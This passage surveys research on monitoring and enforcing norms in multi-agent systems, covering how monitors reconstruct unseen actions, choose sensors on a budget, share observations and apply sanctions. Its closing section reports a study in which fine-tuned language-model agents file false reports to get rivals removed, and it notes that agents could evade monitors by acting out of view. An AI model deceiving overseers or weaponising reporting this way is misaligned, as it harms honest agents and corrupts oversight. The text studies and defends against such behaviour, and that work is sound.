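| 20% | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 | 23 | 50 | 37 + 0 |
| 40% | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 | 32 | 56 | 45 + 0 |
| 60% | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 | 42 | 68 | 55 + 0 |
| 80% | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 | 56 | 78 | 69 + 0 |

For the robots, the approximate method detected slightly more violations in total, because only it counts discovered violations. The exhaustive method did better with random norms, where some actions depended on what other agents did at the same time.

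Criado and Such also included obligations in the random simulations and measured how often the monitors detected that an agent had fulfilled a norm. When they varied the share of actions observed, the detection rates for fulfilled norms were within three percentage points of those for violations.

Reconstruction works best when agents have few possible actions. In the random simulations, the approximate method raised detection from 53% to 98% with two possible actions, but only from 31% to 39% with 128. The split between identified and discovered cases may not be fully reliable, because one pair of figures for fulfilled norms adds up to 103%.

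The number of corridors had a similar effect. With about one exit per office, the share of violations detected rose from 51% to 98%. With more exits, it rose from 41–49% to 53–69%. The robots in the first case usually had only one possible move, so many of their violations were probably unavoidable.

The agents in all these simulations acted at random. Agents that know where the cameras are could make reconstruction less effective by breaking norms out of view and choosing routes that fit several explanations. The paper also reports no running times, so its only evidence on speed is the worst-case complexity and the exhaustive method's failure to handle most large cases.

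### Choosing whom to watch

*Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) considers a monitor that chooses which agents to watch, because it can watch only a limited number in each step. It uses the action descriptions to predict what each agent could do next, then watches the agents most likely to do something it should report.

If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor takes that action for granted and watches someone else. It ranks the other agents by multiplying two fractions:

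- The *interest factor* is the share of the agent's possible actions that might break a prohibition or fulfil an obligation, given what the monitor knows.
- The *confidence factor* is the share of those possible actions that would certainly do so.

In the paper's example, three users share a file system, and nobody may open a file that someone else has open. The first user has not started a session, so starting one is the only possible action. The second has file 1 open and can upload, download or close it. The norm forbids none of these actions, so the second user's rank is 0. The third can end the session, open file 1 or open file 2. Only opening file 1 is forbidden, so both factors are 1/3 and the rank is 1/9, or about 0.11 (the paper misprints it as 0.17). A monitor that can watch only one user therefore watches the third and catches that user opening file 1.

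The ranking works poorly when the norm condition is hidden. Suppose the monitor doesn't know whether anyone has file 1 open. The third user's interest factor is still 1/3, but the confidence factor falls to 0, and so does the rank. The monitor then treats this user like the second, who cannot break the norm. A designer could avoid this by giving uncertain cases a small positive confidence factor, or by occasionally watching agents at random.

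The prediction covers only what agents can do, not what they want to do. The ranking treats all agents as equally likely to break norms, though Criado and Such note that a monitor could weight it by an agent's record or a norm's importance.

They compared their method with a monitor that picks agents at random. One test used random norms and up to 100 agents. The other used more than 2,900 US laws on patient confidentiality, with up to 100 simulated doctors who received requests for patients' data and decided at random whether to check the law before sending it. The table shows the percentage of violations detected:

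| Agents watched | Random norms: random choice | Random norms: approximate prediction | Patient data: random choice | Patient data: approximate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| 40% | 26 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| 60% | 40 | 61 | 60 | 77 |
| 80% | 52 | 76 | 80 | 95 |

The average relative gains were 57% and 32%, and the results for fulfilled norms were similar. As with reconstruction, an exhaustive version considers all the agents' actions together. In systems with at most five agents, it detected about 11% more than the approximate version. However, it could not finish the patient-data test in a reasonable time. The paper omits running times for lack of space.

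The doctors' behaviour was artificial, although the laws were real. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because a human auditor would probably already focus on doctors whose patients' data the law protects.

### How a false assumption leads to a false accusation

Criado and Such require their reconstruction to be sound, meaning that it raises no false alarms, and Bollig sets a similar condition for systems that diagnose faults. Both guarantees hold only for runs that the model allows.

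The monitor can infer that r2 broke the norm only because the example has no action for standing still. If a real robot can wait, r2 may have stayed in d and done nothing wrong, but the monitor would still report a violation. Criado and Such left waiting out of the example for simplicity, and in the random simulations the monitor could always observe it. If a designer adds waiting as an action that the monitor cannot observe, the monitor no longer reports r2, which is correct because r2 may have waited.

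Other assumptions can fail in similar ways:

| Assumption | What actually happens | The false report |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has its described effect | A camera sees r1 leave for b, but r1 breaks down on the way, and another robot then enters b from f | The other robot entered an occupied office |
| Only the agents change anything | A technician carries r3 from e to a | r3 moved into a while r1 was there |
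| The action descriptions and the map are correct | r2 leaves d through a new door and enters c, which is empty | r2 entered a or e while it was occupied |
| The recorded starting positions are correct | r3 started in d, not e, so e was empty when r2 entered it | r2 entered an occupied office |

The first problem requires a monitor that allows for failed actions. In *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan*, Micalizio and Torasso's monitor leaves an action's outcome open when the observations don't determine it, then infers it within a limited time from certain later actions. In the robot example, the monitor would not infer that r1 had reached b until it detected r1 doing something possible only from there.

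Observing the environment directly helps a monitor detect changes that no agent causes. Criado (2018) describes monitoring with sensors that detect actions and measure properties such as temperature. A position sensor would confirm that r3 was in a, but not that a technician had carried it there, so the monitor could still identify the wrong party as responsible.

Unknown starting positions are less dangerous than wrong ones. The published algorithm can start with an empty partial state. In the office example, it would determine that r1 had been in a, because it observed r1 leaving, and that one step later r3 was in a. Every move that could have brought r3 there was forbidden, so the monitor would detect r3's violation without knowing where r3 came from. It would miss r2's violation, because r2 could have been anywhere.

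Sometimes the next observation shows that an assumption is false. If r2 went through the new door to c and a camera then saw it leave c, no move in the model could explain how it had got there. The monitor of Cimatti and colleagues would report "out-of-model" here. The approximate algorithm skips a robot that has no possible action, so a designer should add an alarm for this case. The alarm would not detect the technician moving r3, because what the cameras see is consistent with r3 having moved by itself.

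## Dividing the monitoring among observers with limited resources

In the office example, the monitor had to use the cameras already installed. Usually someone has to decide which cameras to buy. Bulling and colleagues' test shows whether a set of monitors is sufficient for a norm, but it does not account for what the monitors cost. A designer with a limited budget has to find the affordable set that detects the most important violations.

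### Choosing monitors on a budget

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, give each monitor a price and a list of facts it can check. Each norm has a penalty, the harm to society if an agent breaks it. They assume sanctions are heavy enough to deter any violation the monitors can detect, so making a norm's violations detectable prevents that harm. The aim is to choose monitors that prevent as much harm as possible within a budget.

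Suppose a station can spend 5 on monitors. A smoke detector costs 1, a door camera costs 2 and a ticket reader costs 3. There are three norms: no smoking (harm 3), no boarding without a ticket (harm 8) and no boarding first class with a standard ticket (harm 4). The smoke detector alone is enough to monitor the smoking ban, but monitoring either boarding norm requires both the camera and the reader.

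| Monitors | Cost | Norms covered | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector and camera | 3 | smoking | 3 |
| Smoke detector and reader | 4 | smoking | 3 |
| Camera and reader | 5 | both boarding norms | 12 |
| All three | 6 | all | over budget |

Buying the cheapest monitors first covers one norm, while the most expensive pair covers two and prevents four times as much harm.

Trying every combination works for three monitors but not for many more. Each monitor can check the state before an action, the state after it, both or neither, so ten monitors allow more than a million placements and twenty allow about a trillion. Krzisch and colleagues therefore list the placements that can detect violations of each norm, and then use one of two quick methods to choose among them:

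- *Norm independence* takes the norm with the greatest harm and buys the cheapest monitors that cover it, then moves on to the next norm.
- *Add and update* divides each norm's harm by the cost of the monitors it still needs, and takes the norm with the highest ratio. Monitors already bought count as free.

In the station, norm independence starts with boarding without a ticket and selects the camera and the reader, which is the best choice. Add and update starts with smoking, whose ratio is 3, compared with 1.6 for boarding without a ticket. It then has only 4 units of resources left, which is not enough for the other two monitors.

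In experiments on eight standard planning problems, add and update came closer to the best solution than norm independence did on almost all of them. It also handled almost 300 norms in under a second, while exhaustive search became impractical with far fewer. However, Krzisch and colleagues could compare the methods with the true optimum only on problems small enough for exhaustive search. They also assumed that the monitors always see the result of an action, which makes the problem easier. Neither method comes with a guarantee, and the station example shows that add and update can miss three quarters of the preventable harm.

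### A choice with a guarantee

*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) gives a method that does have a guarantee. The method chooses the sensors once, before the system starts, because in many places they are hard to swap later.

The method scores each set of sensors. Detecting a violation may require information about the forbidden action, the condition that brings the norm into force and the condition that ends it. The score for a norm is the share of these elements that the sensors reveal, and the total score is the sum over all norms.

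In Criado's example, the residents of a smart home may not raise the thermostat, lower it, or open a window while the air conditioning is on. The budget is 5. A window sensor costs 1 and scores 1/3, because it reveals one of the three elements of the window norm. It cannot detect any violation, because it does not show whether the air conditioning is on. A sensor on the air conditioning costs 5 and scores 2⅔, because it covers both thermostat norms completely and reveals two elements of the window norm.

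The program builds two sets of sensors. For the first, it repeatedly adds the sensor that raises the score most, and for the second, the sensor that raises the score most per unit of cost. It keeps the set with the higher score, which is always at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than it would to part of that set. The score has this property because it gives credit for seeing part of a norm. Actual detection lacks it, since the station's camera detects no violations alone but makes two norms detectable once the reader is there. The method can therefore choose a pair that covers fewer norms. The smoke detector and the reader score 2⅓ and the camera and the reader score 2, so the method picks the first pair, which covers only the smoking ban. Criado also allows the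 designer to weight norms by importance. If we use the harms as weights, the two pairs score 11 and 12 out of 15, and the method picks the better pair, the camera and the reader.

For unreliable sensors, Criado multiplies the score by the chance that every sensor in the set works. Adding a backup sensor that reveals nothing new therefore lowers the score, even though it cannot make detection worse.

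Criado compared the method with three others in random simulations with up to 100 agents and 50 sensors, and with two of them in four planning problems. One of the three methods first selects the sensors that use the fewest resources. Another uses the predictions from *Selective Norm Monitoring* to choose new sensors at every step. The third tries every set of sensors that the available resources allow, which is possible only in small systems.

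| Compared with | Violations and fulfilments that Criado's method detected |
|---|---|
| Cheapest sensors first | 7–29% more |
| New choice at every step, random simulations | 1–8% fewer, in 77–94% less time |
| New choice at every step, planning problems | 17–114% more |
| Best affordable set | 83–89% as many |

The monitor that can change its sensors did worse partly because agents in most of the planning problems had many possible actions, which made them hard to predict. A monitor must also watch an agent the whole time to conclude that the agent did *not* do something. This is necessary to establish that an agent ignored an obligation or respected a prohibition, but not to catch it performing a forbidden action. The figures combine all of these cases, so changing sensors might look better if the designer only wanted to catch forbidden actions.

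Criado's method had a modest advantage over buying the cheapest sensors. In the larger simulations, with 20% of the money needed to buy every sensor, it made 44% of norms at least partly detectable, compared with 39% for buying the cheapest. With 80% of the money, the figures were 94% and 91%. Sensors that revealed more tended to cost more in these simulations, which probably helped the simpler method. In the station and the smart home, the cheap sensors are poor value, so the choice of sensors matters more.

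### Sharing observations

The sensors may belong to separate monitors. Sending all their data to one central computer is simple, but if that computer fails, all monitoring stops. This setup may also gather sensitive data, such as the location of every car, in one place.

Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, in *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, connect the monitors in a network. At each step, every monitor records the facts it can see and passes them to its neighbours, along with any observations it received in the previous step, so an observation takes one step to cross each link. The monitor responsible for a norm reports a violation when every run that is consistent with its information contains one.

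Take the rule that a robot may not go through the front door at night and leave it open. A light sensor on the roof detects whether it is night (the norm condition). A unit at the door detects robots passing and whether the door is open (the outcome). The two are neighbours, and a robot passes in the last step of the night:

| Step | What happens | What the door unit has | What the roof sensor has |
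|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | night, door closed | door closed now | night now |
| 2 | day, a robot has just passed, door open | robot passed and door open now, night in step 1: **violation** | day now, door closed in step 1 |
| 3 | day, someone closes the door | door closed now, day in step 2 | day now, robot passed and door open in step 2: **violation** |

If the door unit checks the norm, it detects the violation immediately, because the norm's condition concerns the earlier state and the message about it arrives in time. The roof sensor would detect the violation one step late. It therefore makes sense to give such a norm to the monitor that observes the outcome.

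In an example from Testerink and colleagues, a car may use a priority lane without a permit only until traffic becomes dense. One monitor observes the lane, another the traffic density and a third the permits, with the density monitor between the other two. If a car stays in the lane as traffic becomes dense and gets a permit one step later, the density monitor detects the violation one step late, because it has to wait for information about the lane and the permit. The lane monitor would need two steps, because information about the permit has to cross two links.

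In general, the delay is at most the number of links between the responsible monitor and the farthest one whose observations it needs. Testerink and colleagues did not measure how many messages this takes, but we can calculate a limit by assuming that each monitor sends one message to each neighbour per step. Ten monitors in a line then send 18 messages per step and may need nine steps to detect a violation. If all ten are directly connected, they need at most one step but send 90 messages in that step.

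Testerink (2017), in *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, contrasts this with a method by Bauer and Falcone in which monitors pass on partly evaluated formulas instead of observations. Suppose a supervisor must approve a job in the first step, and the robot must eventually file a report. One monitor sees approvals and the other sees reports. The supervisor approves in step 1, and the robot files its report in step 2:

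1. After step 1, the approval monitor has checked its part. What remains is "the robot filed a report in step 1 or will file one later". The report monitor has seen no report, so what remains for it is "the supervisor approved in step 1, and the robot will file a report later".
2. Each monitor sends its remaining formula to the other.
3. In step 2, the report monitor sees the report. This makes the formula it received true, so the agents have complied and monitoring can stop.

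With this method, each monitor sends at most one message per step, but every monitor must be able to reach all the others, and they all check the same formula. Observation sharing works on a network of any shape, and each monitor can have its own norms. The better choice therefore depends on whether the system has a shared channel, as the electronics inside a car do.

Testerink also notes that the designer can assign each norm to exactly one monitor, which is efficient, or to at least two, so that monitoring continues if one fails.

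### "Before" without a common clock

Both methods assume that the monitors are synchronized, so each can tell which state a message describes. But agents on different computers often have no common clock, and messages may arrive late or in the wrong order.

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), one event comes before another if the same agent performed it earlier, if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects two events, neither comes before the other, regardless of clock time. A rule about an agent's decision can then refer only to events before that decision, which are the ones the agent could have learned about.

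In Bollig's main example, a test agent and a security agent check a change to a program, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed and the security agent has cleared the change, with no later bad news from either. Both results must concern the version it is about to merge. Suppose the test agent goes through these events:

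| Event | What the test agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | starts testing the new version |
| 2 | records that the tests have passed |
| 3 | sends a report to the committer |
| 4 | records that a further test has failed |
| 5 | sends an update to the committer |

The committer receives the report and decides while the update is still on its way. The test agent's latest event before the decision is event 3. As of that event, the tests had passed and none had failed since, so the committer may merge if the security agent has also cleared the change. A central log sorted by time would show the failure before the merge, and a monitor using that log would report a violation.

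Bollig's verdict is fair to the committer, which could not have known about the failure, but it does not prevent the faulty version from being merged. A designer who cares more about preventing such merges could forbid merging until the test agent reports that it has finished all its tests.

To apply such rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, which is a list of how many of each agent's events lie in its past. It attaches this list to every message, along with the latest values that the rules need. The receiver compares the counts and keeps the newer information about each agent. If the update arrives before the older report, the committer sets its count for the test agent to 5. When the report then arrives with a count of 3, the committer keeps the newer information. This avoids the permanently wrong verdict that the checkpoint automaton gave when two records arrived in reverse order.

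Bollig proved that the monitor's answer always matches the definition of the logic, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The monitor added little overhead. For the full merge rule with four agents, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The amount of added data grows with the number of agents and the length of the rules. In a test with 16 simple conditions, going from 2 to 32 agents raised it from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message.

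Bollig also had GPT-6 Astra write two small workflows with such rules, three times each, from short descriptions. All six final versions worked. In one run, the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, but the tests it had written exposed the mistake. The evaluation did not measure how often the rules prevent bad merges in real projects. The method also depends on messages carrying the clocks. If two agents exchanged information through a shared file that the system did not track, the monitor would not count one agent's events as coming before the other's.

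### Giving monitors a reason to cooperate

So far, every monitor has sent the others whatever data they need. Monitors with different owners may withhold data, because sending it takes bandwidth and may reveal private information.

In *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone let monitors trade information. In their smart home example, the kitchen monitor has to check that the gas valve is never open while the residents are asleep, but it cannot detect whether they are asleep. The motion monitor can, but it needs the state of the coffee maker to check a rule of its own, and the kitchen monitor can provide that. The two agree to share these facts for a fixed number of events. A coordinating program uses model checking to determine whether a set of such trades would give all the monitors what they requested without exceeding their budgets.

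In a test with 10,000 random LTL formulas, monitors that traded reached a verdict on 9,020, compared with 5,760 for monitors that did not. Trading cannot help a monitor that has nothing the others can use, even if its norm is the most important one. Catta and colleagues also assume that the monitors send true information.

The incentive problem is harder when the agents themselves have to do the monitoring, for example when members of a forum check one another's posts. Suppose checking a post takes 1 unit of effort, one post in ten breaks the rules, and each bad post that gets through does 0.2 units of harm to each of the 100 members. A check then prevents 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units of harm on average, so it is worth the effort. But the checker's own share of this benefit is only 0.02 units, so each member would rather leave the work to others.

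Paying members 15 tokens for each violation they find, and nothing otherwise, works better than paying them 1.5 tokens per check. Paying per check doesn't solve the problem, because a member could take the money, approve every post unread and be right nine times out of ten. With payment per violation, an honest check earns 1.5 tokens on average and skipping the work earns nothing. If we assume that a token is worth one unit of effort, the average payment is worth more than the effort of checking. Others must be able to confirm a reported violation, or members could profit from false accusations. A fee of 1.5 tokens per post would cover the payments.

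Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) developed payments of this general kind in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*. The money comes from the fees that agents pay to use the system rather than from fines, because an agent that owes a fine could leave and rejoin under another name. They showed that this leads to perfect enforcement in some settings and that, where perfect enforcement is impossible, the designer can make violations as rare as desired.

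Monitoring is hard to sustain when agents break norms deliberately and checkers earn money only by finding violations. If forum members checked every post, nobody would break the rules. The checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, and violations would start again. The forum could plant a few fake violations and pay members who report them, so that checking stays worthwhile even when everyone else complies.

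## Acting on a verdict: blocking, undoing and sanctioning

The wording of a norm limits what the system can do about a violation. If a prohibition (C, F, O) has no outcome clause, the system can block a forbidden action as soon as an agent attempts it. With an outcome clause, the attempt does not settle the matter. Take the rule that a robot may not go through the front door at night and leave it open. When the robot reaches the door, the system cannot tell whether someone else will close it in the same step. It has four possible responses:

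| Response | At the door | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block every risky action | No robot may go out at night | This also stops robots that would have left the door closed |
| Predict the outcome | Block the robot only if nobody is near enough to close the door | The prediction may be wrong |
| Undo the effect | A motor closes the door | An intruder may already be inside |
| Impose a sanction | The robot loses points | The door stays open |

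Undoing an action requires control over its effects, as the Journal of Applied Logics survey notes. A messaging platform has this control because it can decline to deliver a message, but road authorities mostly lack it. Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody can realistically put speed bumps on a motorway, so it is unclear how to make speeding there impossible.

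Obligations with deadlines are even harder to enforce by blocking. An agent violates one by not acting before the deadline, and the system can't stop the deadline from passing. To prevent the violation, the system would have to perform the action itself, for example by paying a bill from the customer's account.

### Stopping a run or editing it

Research on computer security has established which norms a program can enforce by intervening in a run. The simplest intervention is to halt the run at the first forbidden action. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may not send messages after reading a file, so that it cannot leak what it has read:

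| The program attempts to | What gets through |
|---|---|
| send a message | the message |
| read a file | the reading |
| send another message | nothing, and the program stops |

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call an enforcer of this kind a truncation automaton. They require every enforcer to let through only what complies with the norm and to preserve the meaning of any run that already complies.

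Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later proved, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that if the monitor must leave compliant runs unchanged, truncation automata can enforce exactly the safety properties that meet two minor conditions. A safety property is a norm whose violation no later action can repair. The conditions are that a program can decide whether a finite run complies, and that doing nothing complies.

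The limit follows from the choice an enforcer faces when a run violates a norm and a later action could repair the violation. Halting the run may cut off an agent that was about to make the repair, but letting the run continue may leave the violation in place if the agent takes no further action.

An edit automaton avoids this choice because it can also suppress actions and insert them. In an example from *Edit Automata*, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. The automaton holds back the taking until the payment arrives, then releases both together:

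| The customer attempts to | What gets through |
|---|---|
| take 3 apples | nothing yet |
| pay for 3 apples | taking 3 apples and paying for them |
| take 2 apples | nothing yet |
| browse | a warning, and the sale is off |

If every run eventually ends, this method can enforce any norm whose violations a program can recognise. The automaton holds back actions until the run so far complies, and then releases them. If the run never complies again, the automaton releases only its longest compliant beginning.

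Norms are harder to enforce on runs that never end. Ligatti and colleagues showed that, under the same two conditions, edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when it returns to compliance again and again, as a series of completed sales does. The class includes all safety properties, and edit automata can enforce almost nothing outside it. For example, a norm may require every library book to come back eventually. If at least one book is always on loan, an edit automaton would hold back the first loan forever, even if each book would be returned, because there is never a moment when all the books are in.

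Holding actions back also requires the automaton to simulate their execution. This works for database entries, but Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then cancel the email. Many agents choose each step based on the result of the last one, so the enforcer may have to let each permitted action through before it considers the next. If it must, and agents may attempt actions in any order, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties, as Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2003. Editing therefore loses most of its extra power for a robot or an assistant that uses real tools.

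### Looking far enough ahead

Blocking the forbidden action itself can come too late. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right. The left corridor has two sections and ends in a forbidden room, while the right corridor leads to a room where the robot may stay. The corridors are one-way, and the robot has to move at every step. This is a concrete version of an example by Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, whose enforcer looks a fixed number of steps ahead:

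| Steps the enforcer looks ahead | Does it permit the left turn? | What happens if the robot tries to go left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | It has no permitted move in the second section |
| 2 | yes | It has no permitted move in the first section |
| 3 | no | It has to go right, and complies |

In the first two cases, the enforcer forbids the only move left. The model then deadlocks, and a real robot that could not stop would enter the forbidden room anyway.

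To enforce a norm that something must always be true, the enforcer has to know that the agents can keep complying forever. In a finite model, a run that continues forever must return to an earlier state, so looking as many steps ahead as there are states is enough. Alechina and colleagues show that for some norms the enforcer may have to look as far as the longest path that never repeats a state.

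The designer can often do this work in advance. The designer starts a list with the forbidden room and keeps adding every state from which all moves lead to a state on the list. This adds the second section and then the first, but not the junction, because the robot can still go right from there. While the system runs, the enforcer then only has to look one step ahead and check whether the next state is on the list. Alechina and colleagues prove that this works for any norm that requires a condition to hold in every state, even if the condition also refers to a fixed number of later steps. Building the list takes polynomial time. Looking one step ahead is also enough without a list if the system can always stay in its current state and that state complies.

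No enforcer of this kind can perfectly enforce an obligation that has no deadline, because the agent can always comply later. An enforcer that permits every compliant run can therefore never intervene. If it sets its own deadline, it also blocks agents that would have complied after that deadline.

These results assume that the enforcer has a complete model of the system and remembers the whole run. The model contains only states, not the actions of individual agents, so the designer still needs something like the priority rule to decide which of two robots may enter an office.

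### Should the system block or punish?

Sanctions leave agents free to break a norm when they have a good reason, such as a medical emergency in a driverless taxi. Dybalova and colleagues combine the organisation language 2OPL with agents that decide for themselves whether to comply. Each agent weighs its goals against the sanctions, much as the rescue team's planner does, and breaks a norm if complying would prevent something with a higher priority.

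This arrangement is weak because the agent's programmer sets the priorities, and a programmer who cares little about fines can write an agent that treats a trivial errand as an emergency. The norm designer can raise the sanction, but that also discourages justified violations. Reviewing cases afterwards and cancelling the sanction where the agent had a good reason would help, if agents can count on that review.

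A single sanction also gives an agent no reason to comply late. Dybalova and colleagues have their agents drop any plan that would miss its deadline, because they would be sanctioned anyway. A borrower who reasoned this way would keep an overdue book. A chain of norms like the one for late invoices would avoid this.

The best argument for blocking is that some harm is irreversible. Blocking also works on agents that sanctions do not deter, but it stops justified violations too. A compromise is to block an action until a person confirms it, as an AgentSpec rule can do for bank transfers. This works only when the action can wait, so it does not suit a car that has to brake within a second.

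Sanctions also have to be large enough. If an agent cares only about its average result and keeps what it gained, a sanction deters it only if

chance of detection × size of the sanction > gain from the violation

In GeoSense, Dybalova and colleagues' test game, a truck can lose 500 points for entering a forbidden area. Suppose a shortcut through the area is worth 100 points. If the monitor detects one entry in ten, the truck loses an average of 50 points per entry, so it still gains by taking the shortcut. The sanction deters it only if the chance of detection is above 20%.

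Better monitoring can therefore replace harsher punishment. In one of Criado and Such's simulations, inferring unseen moves raised detection from 31% to 52%. If a violation gained an agent 100 points, that increase would lower the smallest effective sanction from about 323 points to about 192.

False accusations weaken deterrence. Suppose the monitor fines half the trucks that enter the area, but also 40% of those that stay out. A truck then loses 250 points on average by entering and 200 by staying out. The difference is only 50 points, so the shortcut is worth taking again. The deterrent effect equals the sanction multiplied by the difference between the rates at which violators and compliant agents are fined.

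### When agents abuse the enforcement

False accusations are the main problem in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the July 2026 study in which language-model agents report one another and the sanction is removal. It uses three simulated environments, each normally lasting 15 rounds:

- *Social media*: agents advertise products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, under norms adapted from Meta's advertising standards.
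- *Chatbots*: pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer, under norms adapted from OpenAI's policies.
- *Fishing*: agents take fish from a shared lake, which collapses if they take too many, under norms adapted from a United Nations code for fisheries.

Half the agents in each population were "bad". The researchers made some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others with prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. With four kinds of bad agent and three environments, there were 12 settings.

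Under the simplest mechanism, which removes every reported agent, the fine-tuned bad agents filed false reports against their competitors without being trained to. On social media and among the chatbots, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the bad agents mostly reported real violations. This difference is consistent with strategic reporting, since an advertiser benefits from removing any rival, while a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish.

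The study compares five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | It removes the reported agent |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report, and the mechanism removes the agent only if the model confirms a violation |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but if the model rejects the report, the mechanism removes the reporter |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's record, and the model checks an agent only once the reports against it carry enough weight |
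| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report damages the reporter's record more than the last |

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f). It starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. EscRepVote counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

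| Confirmed reports | Rejected reports | Reputation in RepVote | Reputation in EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

An agent that makes ten false reports needs 20 confirmed reports to keep its starting reputation in RepVote and 330 in EscRepVote. This calculation treats each reporter separately, but two agents with a reputation of 0.5 can still trigger a check by reporting the same target.

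The study measures a true positive rate, the share of violators that a mechanism removes, and a false positive rate, the share of compliant agents that it removes. It combines them in a score that is 1 for removing agents at random and higher for better mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 settings | Highest of 12 settings |
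|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The best mechanism had half the false positive rate of the naive one at the same true positive rate. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it used less computation for checking than Checked. Backfire did very well when bad agents filed many false reports, because each rejected report exposed a bad agent. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes or for errors by the checking model. On social media with agents told only to win, Backfire had about the same true positive rate as EscRepVote but roughly twice the false positive rate.

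EscRepVote was robust because it evaluates reporters on their whole record, and because a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never gets it removed from the system. The exact scores are less reliable than this general pattern. With fine-tuned agents on social media, EscRepVote scored 2.76 with eight runs per setting but 3.40 in a separate test with four, so small differences between mechanisms mean little.

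Two models judge violations in the study. The *evaluation verifier*, GPT-5 mini, reads each agent's actions and written reasoning, and its labels determine which agents count as violators in the results. The *runtime verifier*, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, checks reports during the simulation and receives the reported agent's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers withheld the reasoning because a real platform can read an agent's posts but usually not its private reasoning.

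The mechanisms are therefore scored against a standard they cannot fully apply. If an agent's reasoning reveals that it invented a customer's praise, but the post looks genuine, the evaluation verifier can label the agent a violator while the runtime verifier cannot detect the violation. Some of the missed violations may be impossible to detect from actions alone, however good the runtime model is. The evaluation verifier's labels are also imperfect. They matched those of a more expensive model for 81–89% of agents, and missed violations were more common than false positives.

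Removal combines a sanction with blocking, because the removed agent loses its future rewards and cannot break any more norms. The scores show only which agents each mechanism removed, not whether the threat of removal made the others behave better. The threat also weakens over time. With 16 advertisers sharing at most 64 votes a round, an average agent loses up to 40 votes if it is removed after round 5, but nothing if it is removed after the last round.
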